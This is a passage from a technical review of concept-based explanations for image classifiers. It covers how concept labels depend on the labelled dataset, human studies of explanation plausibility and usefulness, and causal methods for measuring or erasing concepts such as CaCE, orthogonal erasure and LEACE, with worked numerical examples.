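The difference probably arises because a concept unit outputs a continuous value, which can carry more information about the bird than a human label that records only whether the concept is present. Earlier work had found that forcing these values towards "present" or "absent" reduced accuracy a lot. For each type of bird, on average only two of the model's ten most important concepts were also among the ten most important in an explanation based on human labels. A unit named after a wing colour may therefore contribute to the decision through something other than wing colour.

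The choice of labelled images can also change the names. In the 2023 study, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same ResNet-18 twice, once with images from ADE20K and once with Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. Their simplest method predicts the network's output from each image's labels. For an ice hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a corn field, "dog" was important only with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

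They also ran Network Dissection, which labels individual units, with each collection. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels (69 by the count in their appendix). One unit was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of the other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant". Units that respond to several concepts can't explain most of the very different labels, because only seven of the 69 units in the appendix exceeded the usual threshold for both of their labels.

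Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each collection of labelled images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use the full activation vectors. An explanation restricted to named concepts would probably match fewer.

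A simple safeguard would be to run an explanation with two collections and trust only the concepts that appear both times. Among the top concepts in their comparison, this would leave only "bed" for a bedroom and nothing for the hockey arena.

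## Testing explanations on people

Explanations made of named concepts are meant for people to read, so Zhou and colleagues also tested theirs in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In both, raters saw two explanations of the same prediction, one from "Robot A" and one from "Robot B". They judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable, and could add a written comment.

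### Two explanations of one decision

In the first experiment, both robots were the same network making the same decision, and only the explanation method differed. Zhou and colleagues compared Interpretable Basis Decomposition with the labelled units of Network Dissection and with the single heatmaps of CAM and Grad-CAM. They used the place-classification versions of all four of their networks. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, which marked the top 20% of pixels and could be labelled with a concept. Each of the six comparisons had 200 ratings from at least 40 people. For every network, raters on average found Interpretable Basis Decomposition more reasonable than the alternative.

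In the comparisons with CAM and Grad-CAM, the decomposition shows several heatmaps instead of one and also adds names, so raters may have liked either difference. On one image, a rater preferred the decomposition because it gave "more pictures and details", while another preferred the single heatmap as "simpler and slightly more accurate". Four heatmaps with random names would have been a useful control.

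The comparison with Network Dissection is fairer, since both methods show several named heatmaps. But one comment suggests that raters were judging how well the concepts fit the scene. For a picture of a locker room, a rater chose the decomposition because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room", which anyone who knows locker rooms can judge without knowing anything about the network.

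### Two networks with the same answer

In the second experiment, the two robots were different networks that used the same explanation method. One was always ResNet-50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50 whose convolutions Zhou and colleagues had mirrored left to right. They used only images that both networks classified the same way, so the raters had to pick the better network from a single pair of explanations.

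The mirrored network served as a control. It treats a picture as the original network would treat its mirror image, so neither network should be much better than the other. Raters mostly judged the two equivalent, which suggests that small accidental differences between explanations did not sway them.

Raters using Interpretable Basis Decomposition could identify ResNet-50 as more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The method did better than CAM on this task, but was only "similar to or marginally better than Grad-CAM". Splitting the evidence into named concepts helped little, if at all, compared with Grad-CAM's single heatmap.

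Differences in the accuracy of the concept vectors could also explain the result, regardless of the quality of the decisions. The vectors are more accurate in ResNet-50 than in the other three networks, so an explanation of AlexNet will contain more wrong concept names, even when AlexNet made its decision for good reasons. One rater preferred ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 partly because it "correctly saw 'work surface'", but an error in naming such a concept can come from the concept vector as easily as from the network.

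### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

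People's ratings of Interpretable Basis Decomposition are evidence that its explanations are plausible. Zhou and colleagues introduce the experiments as a test of whether explanations are "reasonable and convincing to humans", which is consistent with this reading, but their abstract also presents the ratings as showing that the explanations are more faithful. The size of the residual and the effect of removing concepts are better evidence about faithfulness.

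An explanation's faithfulness to the network can conflict with how reasonable it seems to people. Suppose VGG-16 recognises crosswalks partly by an airplane-like feature. A faithful explanation would list "airplane", which raters would probably find unreasonable. A method that replaced "airplane" with "road" would get better ratings but misdescribe the network. Choosing between the methods by their ratings would then favour the one that hides the network's mistakes, although finding such mistakes is a main reason for wanting explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

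Researchers still use preference ratings. *TraCE* (2026), a study of concepts for explaining video classifiers, also shows people two explanations side by side and asks them to rate, on a five-point scale, which one better helps them understand the prediction. Language models that explain their own answers raise the same problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

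People can give better evidence about an explanation if they have to predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes such a test for language models. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. For the topiary garden, one could ask people whether the network would still answer "topiary garden" if the photograph had no hedge. Their predictions are compared with the network's output, so an explanation can't succeed just by sounding sensible.

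### How many concepts people can use

In their 2023 study, Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to predict a network's output, and varied the number of concepts in the explanation. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each one of four kinds of explanation. Three used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth showed ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

People in the concept groups saw a photograph and marked each concept as present or absent. The explanation was a weighted sum of concepts for each of four classes, and the page updated the four scores as people marked the concepts. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks would give the network's class the highest score. They calculated accuracy from the class that scored highest given each person's marks.

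| Explanation | Concepts recognised when present | Accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When shown more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but their accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps each missed concept mattered less when there were more concepts. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the concepts gave little or no advantage over example images. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, and most groups had only 25 people, so a gap of less than five points between groups could easily be due to chance.

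In the second part of the study, people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often explanations of each size reproduced the network's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than about 32 concepts.

This limit of 32 concepts is tentative because it rests mainly on what participants said they preferred. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16, so the data show a gradual decline and no threshold at 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers looking for faults in a network may accept longer explanations than the study's participants, who had little experience of machine learning. The recognition task was also harder than reading a decomposition, which already lists the contributing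 concepts and shows where they are.

Most concept libraries have far more than 32 concepts (Zhou and colleagues' has 660 and SpLiCE's has 15,000), but nobody has to read a whole library. Zhou and colleagues showed raters at most four heatmaps, and SpLiCE recommends 10 to 30 words per image, which is also within the limit. A short list may, however, leave out much of the evidence. The seven concepts for the topiary garden cover only 54% of the class score, and adding more would make the explanation more complete but harder to read.

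Later studies vary in how many concepts they show. *Clarity* (2026) showed people up to 70 concepts at a time and asked them to judge from those alone whether a model was correct. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, showed only six, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings.

### Whether people can recognise a concept

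Even a short list of concepts is of little use if people can't tell what the concepts refer to. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested whether people could do this for the concepts found by their method, HU-MCD, which discovers concepts without naming them. HU-MCD cuts images into regions with a segmentation model, groups regions that produce similar activations, and represents each group by several directions instead of one.

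Forty-one people recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies, each saw 15 images, five for each of three methods. For each image, they had to match one highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by ten example regions.

People matched the region correctly 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD, compared with 42.93% for ACE, an earlier method that also groups image regions, and 31.22% for MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. Each percentage is based on 205 answers, five per person. Guessing a single concept would give 20%, but people could select up to three if they were unsure, so the chance level depends on how the researchers scored multiple selections. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised the averages. Neither the scoring nor the exclusions are likely to explain the large gap between the methods, because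 the same people used all three.

People also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% for MCD and 46% for ACE. MCD still did worst on matching, because the concepts it found for a class were often nearly the same.

A similar test would be useful for concepts with names. Researchers could show people the elephant's head that LAD highlighted for "large ears" and ask them to choose the best of five names for it. Many would presumably choose "head". This test wouldn't show whether the network relies on a concept, which Grobrügge and colleagues test by deleting and inserting concepts.

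### Making decisions with the help of concepts

Other studies measure whether concepts help people make better decisions. They mostly use concept bottleneck models, which are designed around named concepts, so their results may not apply to decompositions of ordinary networks.

In their first study, Bogani and colleagues asked 363 people to classify ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model classified eight of them correctly. People without help were correct 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 81%, and those who also saw its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", reached 83%. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant.

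On emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were correct 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. This is a substantial gain, but the model was wrong on only two in ten emails, so it adds less than three percentage points to overall accuracy. A second study, in which 342 people told apart two species of sparrow, used concepts that are easier to check, such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively change them to see how the model's answer responds. People who choose to change the concepts may be more careful in general, which could explain part of the benefit.

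In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. With an accurate model, players who saw its concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement was statistically significant in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.042), which assumes in advance that concepts can't make people play worse. A two-tailed test would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

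Concepts also made players agree with the model more often, which helps only when the model is right. In a second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a model that was right on 70% of the images. They agreed with the model's original answer 81.8% of the time when they left its concepts unchanged and 65.6% of the time when they changed some. Furby and colleagues infer that changing the concepts helped the doctors avoid trusting the model too much, but the doctors may have changed concepts mainly on images where they already doubted its answer.

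Even a clear improvement in people's decisions would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

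## From contribution to cause: erasing concepts

In the three-unit example, "wall" contributes 5 of the 9 points in the score for "living room". Those 5 points are one part of a score the network has already calculated. A causal effect compares two calculations, one with the wall and one without it, and the contribution doesn't specify what the calculation without the wall would be.

We can remove the wall from the scene, photograph the room again and run the network on the new picture. Or we can use erasure, which keeps the original photograph but changes the activation vector so that it no longer represents a wall. The results can differ if, for example, the network represents "wall" whenever it detects a sofa, because sofas usually stand in front of walls. Removing the wall from the scene would then hardly change the class score, but erasing "wall" from the activation vector could change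 it a lot.

### Removing a concept from the scene

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of changing the scene. They imagine a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars often appear together. If editing out the cars leaves the output for "bicycle" almost unchanged, cars don't cause the decision, though a method that relies on correlations may still list them. For a concept *C* and a classifier *f* applied to an image *I*, the causal concept effect is

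CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

where E stands for the average over images. This is the average causal effect of the concept: the average output when someone puts the concept into every image, minus the average when someone takes it out of every image. Without the "do", the result would include the effect of everything else that tends to accompany the concept.

To test the idea, Goyal and colleagues generated pictures of a single red or green bar and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They could recolour each test bar without changing anything else, so they knew the true effect of colour. They compared this effect with the difference in output between red and green bars without any intervention, and with the score from TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method.

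| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even when 90% of horizontal bars and only 10% of vertical bars were red, the network learned to ignore colour, yet the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation misled TCAV. The way the score is calculated may also have contributed. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score, so it can reach 1.0 even if every increase is tiny.

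Nobody can recolour the concepts in an ordinary photograph this neatly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short code and, in this case, labels for the class and the concept. Two images generated from the same code but different concept labels should differ only in the concept. They tested this on pictures of bathrooms and showers, with an object pasted into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The true effect of the object was 0.694, and the estimate from the generated pairs was 0.651.

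Estimates for existing photographs were much worse. For these, the autoencoder encodes the photograph and then generates a version with the concept label flipped. The estimate was 0.345 for the same object, about half the true effect, and 0.04 instead of 0.39 for one set of bars. The generator can also pick up the correlations that the method is meant to avoid, for instance by adding cars when asked for bicycles.

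### When changing one concept changes another

CaCE assumes that one can change a concept and leave all the others unchanged. This is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, and sometimes one wants to know the effect of changing related concepts too. For example, if a person in a photograph were older, their hair would probably be greyer.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, allow for such links by adding a causal model of which concepts influence which others, and how. To find the effect of changing a concept, they set its value by hand and let the causal model update the concepts that depend on it. An image generator then edits the photograph to match, and they run the classifier on the edited image.

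They measure effects by the probability of sufficiency. For two yes-or-no variables *v* and *w*, it is

P(*w* would be 1 under do(*v* = 1) | *v* = 0 and *w* = 0)

This measure is the probability that introducing a concept *v* would produce a particular classifier decision *w*, in cases where neither is present. Unlike CaCE, it ignores images that already have the concept or get the decision, and it counts changed decisions rather than changes in a score.

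Bjøru and colleagues applied it to a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, giving them grey hair would change the label to "old" with a probability of 0.318. For glasses, the probability was only 0.002. The effect of grey hair was much larger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). Some of the grey-hair effect may come from the editing, since the researchers concede that their pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality.

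The causal model made a clear difference to the results for a second classifier, which labels faces as attractive or not. For young women without makeup whom the classifier labeled unattractive, the probability that adding makeup would change the label was 0.410. When the researchers treated all the concepts as independent, the probability fell to 0.353, because makeup could no longer alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

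Such results depend on assumptions about what causes what, as well as on the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to set the direction of the causal links, then added their own constraints. Even with the links fixed, the data only narrowed the effect of makeup to between 0.401 and 0.442, so they had to choose the exact rules of the causal model to get a single number.

The probability of sufficiency can also differ sharply from the TCAV score. For women, "arched eyebrows" had a TCAV score of 0.995 for the label "attractive" but a probability of sufficiency of 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows raised the TCAV score. But both figures could be correct, because a change can raise the network's score for the label in almost every image but rarely by enough to change the decision.

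### When the scene changes but the representation does not

Canizales and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal. They first found sets of concepts whose erasure from a network's activation vector changed its prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for pictures of ships. They then used an image generator to remove the things these concepts name from the photographs. In some pictures of ships, they replaced the sea with dirt or grass instead of a white background. Across all the classes they tried, the network gave 96% of the edited images their original classification.

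When they ran the edited images through the networks, the activation vectors still pointed towards the concepts they had removed from the pictures. They conclude that the networks may infer concepts from context, such as a sea from a ship. Another possibility is that the vector for "sea", which comes from CLIP's text encoder, partly represents ships, so erasing it would weaken the evidence for the ship itself. In either case, the prediction can depend on the "sea" direction in the activation vector without depending on the water in the photograph.

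### Erasing "wall" from an activation vector

Erasure doesn't need an image generator or a causal model of the world. According to Canizales and colleagues, an ideal erasure would reduce the chosen concept's strength to zero and leave every other concept's strength unchanged. They measure strength by the cosine between the activation vector and the concept vector, but the example uses dot products because they are simpler.

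The activation vector in the example is (2, 1, 1), and its dot product with both wall = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and sofa = (1, 0, 0) is 2. The simplest way to erase "wall" is to project it out, which means subtracting the wall vector multiplied by its dot product with the activation. This leaves (2, 1, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 1). The strength of "wall" is now zero, but "sofa" has dropped from 2 to 0.8 because the two vectors overlap. With class weights (3, 2, 1), the class score falls from 9 to 2.2.

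**Orthogonal erasure**, which Canizales and colleagues introduce, prevents this side effect. It finds the smallest change to the activation vector that sets the erased concepts to zero and holds the dot products of the others fixed:

*r* = *z* − *CG*⁺(*C*ᵀ*z* − *t*)

*z* is the original activation vector and *r* is the erased one (not the residual). The columns of *C* are the concept vectors, so *C*ᵀ*z* lists their current strengths, and *t* lists their target strengths after erasure. *G* = *C*ᵀ*C* contains the dot products between the concept vectors, and its pseudoinverse *G*⁺ corrects for the overlaps between them.

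In the example, the current strengths of wall and sofa are (2, 2) and the targets are (0, 2), so the difference is (2, 0). Multiplying this by *G*⁺ gives (3.125, −1.875). The method subtracts 3.125 times the wall vector and adds 1.875 times the sofa vector to restore the sofa strength lost through the overlap. The result is (2, −1.5, 1), with a score of 6 − 3 + 1 = 4.

The erased vector has a negative second entry, but the final activations of a network such as ResNet are never negative. No photograph could produce such a vector, so the result shows how the linear head responds to an artificial input.

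Orthogonal erasure also can't always remove one concept while keeping the others fixed. Suppose the library includes "paint" = (0, 1, 0). The wall vector is then 0.6 × sofa + 0.8 × paint, so nothing can remove "wall" while both of the others stay fixed. The formula gives a compromise in which "wall" drops only from 2 to 1 and "sofa" drops from 2 to 1.4. Such conflicts are avoidable with the 150 to 300 concepts that Canizales and colleagues use in a space of 512 dimensions, but not with Zhou and colleagues' 660 concepts in a layer of 512 units.

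**Zeroing a coefficient** erases a concept by setting its coefficient to zero in the SpLiCE decomposition of Bhalla and colleagues, then adding up the remaining terms. If we leave out SpLiCE's penalty and rescaling, the activation vector in the example is again 1.25 × wall + 1.25 × sofa + (0, 0, 1), where (0, 0, 1) is the residual. SpLiCE discards the residual, so erasing "wall" leaves only 1.25 × sofa = (1.25, 0, 0), which scores 3.75.

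This method preserves the coefficients of the other concepts but loses everything the list doesn't cover. In the example, discarding the residual lowered the score from 9 to 8, so removing the wall accounts for only the remaining 4.25 of the drop. The result still has a dot product of 0.75 with the wall vector, because the "sofa" vector overlaps with it. And if the decomposition used a similar concept instead of the one being erased, the erased concept's coefficient is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing.

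**LEACE** works from examples with and without the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can detect a concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for examples with the concept as for examples without it. LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible average change:

*r* = *z* − *W*⁺*PW*(*z* − *μ*)

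The formula subtracts the average vector *μ*, and *W* rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the part that separates the two groups, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the activations already vary equally in every direction and average to zero, LEACE projects out the direction between the two group averages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a steering vector, a common way of removing concepts from generative models, is this special case.

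LEACE moves a concept to its average level in the data, which may not be zero. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction, the two group averages differ along the wall vector, and the average strength of "wall" is 1.5. LEACE then lowers "wall" from 2 to 1.5, giving (1.7, 0.6, 1), which scores 7.3.

| Method | Activation vector | Strength of "wall" | Strength of "sofa" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
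| None | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Projecting out "wall" | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Orthogonal erasure | (2, −1.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Zeroing a coefficient | (1.25, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| LEACE, under the assumptions above | (1.7, 0.6, 1) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.3 |

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the concept may remain detectable within each class. For example, suppose walls raise a unit's activation by 1 in pictures of living rooms and lower it by 1 in equally many pictures of gardens. The average activations with and without walls are already equal, so LEACE does not change the unit, even though its activation still indicates whether a wall is present if the class is known. LEACE can also remove information about the class if the class and the concept are correlated. A variant, SPLINCE,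 prevents this by preserving the covariance between the activations and the class.

LEACE also needs enough data to estimate how the activations vary together. Canizales and colleagues fitted it on 500 images, fewer than the 512 dimensions of CLIP's space, so their estimate was necessarily incomplete.

### When a contribution equals an effect

Orthogonal erasure lowered the score by 5, which is exactly the contribution of "wall" in the original decomposition. To see why, let *d* be the vector that the erasure subtracts, here (0, 2.5, 0). With a linear head, the score drops by *w*·*d*. Writing the class weight vector *w* as 2.5 × wall + 1.5 × sofa + residual gives

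drop = 2.5 (wall·*d*) + 1.5 (sofa·*d*) + residual·*d*

The erasure reduces the strength of "wall" by 2, so wall·*d* = 2. It leaves "sofa" unchanged, so sofa·*d* = 0. The last term is also 0, because *d* is a weighted sum of the two concept vectors and the residual is orthogonal to both. This leaves 2.5 × 2 = 5.

The same argument works for any number of concepts if the head is linear, the erasure can hold the other concepts fixed, and the residual is orthogonal to every concept. Least squares makes the residual orthogonal to the concepts it uses. Under these conditions, a concept's contribution is the effect of orthogonally erasing it from the network's final activation vector.

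Projecting out "wall" lowered the score by 6.8, which also matches what "wall" contributed earlier, when it was the only concept in the decomposition. Like the two decompositions, the two erasures differ in whether they hold "sofa" fixed or let it change, so neither number is the true effect of the wall.

A concept's contribution doesn't match the effect of erasing it if the erasure holds fixed a concept that the decomposition left out. For the class with weights (1, 2, 1), allowing only positive coefficients gave "wall" a coefficient of 2.2 and dropped "sofa". "Wall" then contributes 4.4, but erasing it while holding "sofa" fixed lowers the score by 5. This matters for Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which uses only a few of its 660 concepts for each class.

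The match also fails if the layers above the activation vector are not linear. In the earlier example of max(0, *x* − 1), an activation of 3 had a gradient-based contribution of 3, but setting it to zero lowers the score only from 2 to 0.

### The choice of method changes the result

Suppose a rival class's score stays at 5 however we erase the wall concept. Projection, orthogonal erasure and zeroing the coefficient would all change the decision, but LEACE would not. Whether the wall "caused" the decision therefore depends on how we erase it.

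The differences can be just as large in real networks. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of several language models. They then measured each model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Erasing random directions had no effect.

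The erasure method can change where in a network a concept seems to matter. When part-of-speech information was erased from the language model BERT, an older method called INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had its largest at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so much of INLP's effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL would have overestimated the effect because it damages other useful features. This is plausible, and a method that changes less is generally preferable. But LEACE minimises the average distance that vectors move, so it can still change other concepts, as it did in the example when it lowered "sofa" from 2 to 1.7.

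For networks other than CLIP, erasure is even less precise because it relies on the linear maps into CLIP's space and back. To check those maps, Canizales and colleagues trained separate concept detectors on labelled images to output 1 for images with the concept and 0 for those without. In a ResNet-18, erasing "horns" lowered the horn detector's output only from 0.65 to 0.42, while erasing "wings" lowered the wing detector's from 0.18 to −0.27.

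### Sufficient and contrastive sets

The methods so far erase one concept, but a decision may depend on several. Let *L* be the concept library, *y* the network's prediction for an image, and erase(*z*, *E*) the activation vector after erasing every concept in the set *E*. Canizales and colleagues look for two kinds of set.

- A **sufficient set** *S* keeps the prediction when all other concepts are erased: class(erase(*z*, *L* \ *S*)) = *y*.
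- A **contrastive set** *D* changes the prediction when its concepts are erased together: class(erase(*z*, *D*)) ≠ *y*.

A set is minimal if no smaller set within it also qualifies. The full definition of a sufficient set also requires the prediction to stay the same when any selection of the other concepts is erased, not just when all of them are.

For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone is a minimal sufficient set. One minimal contrastive set for ships is "bay" and "countryside". The activation vector points towards "bay" and away from "countryside", so erasing both makes it less like a bay and more like the countryside. For deer, "forest" alone can be sufficient, and "rack" (a set of antlers) forms a contrastive set with "industrial", which the vector points away from.

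Canizales and colleagues think "industrial" helps separate the antlers from industrial racks. A simpler explanation is that erasing a negative concept adds evidence for that concept, so the vector may then resemble the cars and trucks in the same dataset more.

A test that erases one concept at a time can miss both causes when either one is enough. Suppose the rival class in the living room example has a fixed score of 3, and use orthogonal erasure:

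| Erased | Score for "living room" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | Living room |
| Wall | 4 | Living room |
| Sofa | 6 | Living room |
| Wall and sofa | 1 | Rival class |

Both "wall" and "sofa" matter to the decision, although erasing either one alone leaves it unchanged. Each is a minimal sufficient set, and together they form the only minimal contrastive set. If the rival's score were 7, erasing either concept would change the decision, so each would be a contrastive set, and only the two together would be sufficient.

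With a linear head, the contributions of 5 and 3 show that both concepts matter to the score. In a network with further layers, erasing a concept that matters may not change even the score. For example, if the score depends only on the stronger of two concepts and they are equally strong, erasing either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

Something similar seems to happen when CLIP recognises deer. With orthogonal erasure, "hunting" was a minimal sufficient set for 74% of the correctly classified pictures and "wildlife" for 64%, so either concept alone was enough for at least 38% of them. The most common contrastive set consisted of "wildlife", "hunting", "rack" and "forest". With LEACE, erasing "hunting" alone changed the prediction for 58% of the pictures.

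These figures include only pictures for which erasing the whole vocabulary changes the prediction. In the rest, the network still recognises a deer with every named concept erased, so the empty set is sufficient and the vocabulary can't explain the decision.

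## Why more concepts make causal explanation more expensive

Splitting a class score into contributions from concepts takes little computation, even with a large library. To choose seven concepts, the greedy search in Interpretable Basis Decomposition runs 4,599 small least-squares fits with its library of 660 concepts and would run 104,979 with a library of 15,000, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the library's size.

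Explaining a decision causally means working out what the network would output without certain concepts, and there are far more sets of concepts to erase than there are concepts. Whether an analyst has to try all these sets depends on how the effects of separate concepts combine.

### When effects add up

With a linear head and orthogonal erasure, the effects on a class score simply add up. To find the vector it subtracts, orthogonal erasure multiplies the list of strengths to remove by fixed matrices, so this vector is a sum with one part per erased concept. A linear head turns this into a sum of score changes:

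drop in score = sum over the erased concepts of (coefficient × strength)

With least-squares coefficients, each concept's contribution to the score is its coefficient times its strength, and erasing several concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. In the living room example, erasing both "wall" and "sofa" lowers the score by 5 + 3 = 8, from 9 to 1. Given the coefficients and strengths, *n* concepts need *n* multiplications, so 25 multiplications are enough to work out the effect of erasing any of the 33,554,432 possible sets drawn from 25 concepts.

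A smallest contrastive set is also easy to find in this case. For each rival class, we list how much each concept contributes to the predicted class's lead, then erase the largest contributors first until the rival scores higher. If the rival's score stays at 3, the lead is 6. Erasing "wall" reduces the lead by only 5, but erasing "sofa" as well reduces it by 8 in total, so the rival then scores higher.

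Listing every minimal set can take much longer because there may be a huge number of them. Suppose 25 concepts each contribute 1 to a lead of 12.5. Erasing any 13 changes the decision but erasing any 12 does not, so every group of 13 is a minimal contrastive set, and there are 5,200,300 such groups. Canizales and colleagues studied satellite images of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, and one of their search methods found an average of about 10,200 minimal sufficient sets per image.

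### What stops effects from adding up

When a nonlinear step follows the decomposed layer, the effects of individual concepts no longer add up to their combined effect. Suppose the score in the example passes through one more step, which either subtracts 4 and replaces negative results with 0, or caps the score at 4. The table shows how much the final output drops.

| Erased | Linear head only | Subtract 4, minimum 0 | Cap at 4 |
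|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sofa | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The interaction between two concepts is the drop from erasing both minus the sum of the drops from erasing each alone. It is 0 with the linear head, −3 in the second case and 3 in the third. With the cap, testing one concept at a time would make neither seem to matter. Even a network with a linear head uses a nonlinear step to convert class scores into probabilities, so effects on a probability generally aren't additive.

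Interactions can also involve many concepts at once. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its *m* concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, fixing any group smaller than the full set leaves a 50% chance of "yes". An analyst who measured the average effects of all single concepts and all pairs would find no effect, although the concepts together determine the output.

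Causal explanation is also more complicated when concepts cause one another. Reddy and colleagues describe a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In reality, status influences education and job role, and education influences job role. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so changing status leaves education and job role unchanged and shows only the direct effect of status. The researchers argue that status should have no direct effect on predicted income but may have an indirect one through education and job role.

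The method adds trainable connections between the inputs, based on a causal graph that someone has to supply. In a test on artificial data where one variable affected the outcome only through two others, the average error in that variable's estimated effect was 0.04 with the added connections and 0.08 without them. Supplying the graph becomes harder with more concepts, because 300 concepts form 44,850 pairs, and in each pair one concept might cause the other.

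Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but under their definitions this holds only if the two don't interact. Suppose the output is status times education, both start at 0, and raising status to 1 also raises education to 1. The total effect is 1 × 1 = 1. The direct effect, from changing status alone, is 1 × 0 = 0, and the indirect effect, from changing education alone, is 0 × 1 = 0.

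### The cost of averaging over the other concepts

Reddy and colleagues define the average causal effect of an input *X* on a network's output *Ŷ* as

ACE = E[*Ŷ* | do(*X* = *x*)] − E[*Ŷ* | do(*X* = *x\**)]

where *x* is the value of interest and *x\** is a baseline value. The effect that Goyal and colleagues defined for concepts is the special case where *x* means "present" and *x\** means "absent". Each of the two terms is an average over the values of all the other inputs. To compute it exactly, one runs the network on every combination of those values, multiplies each output by the probability of that combination, and adds the results.

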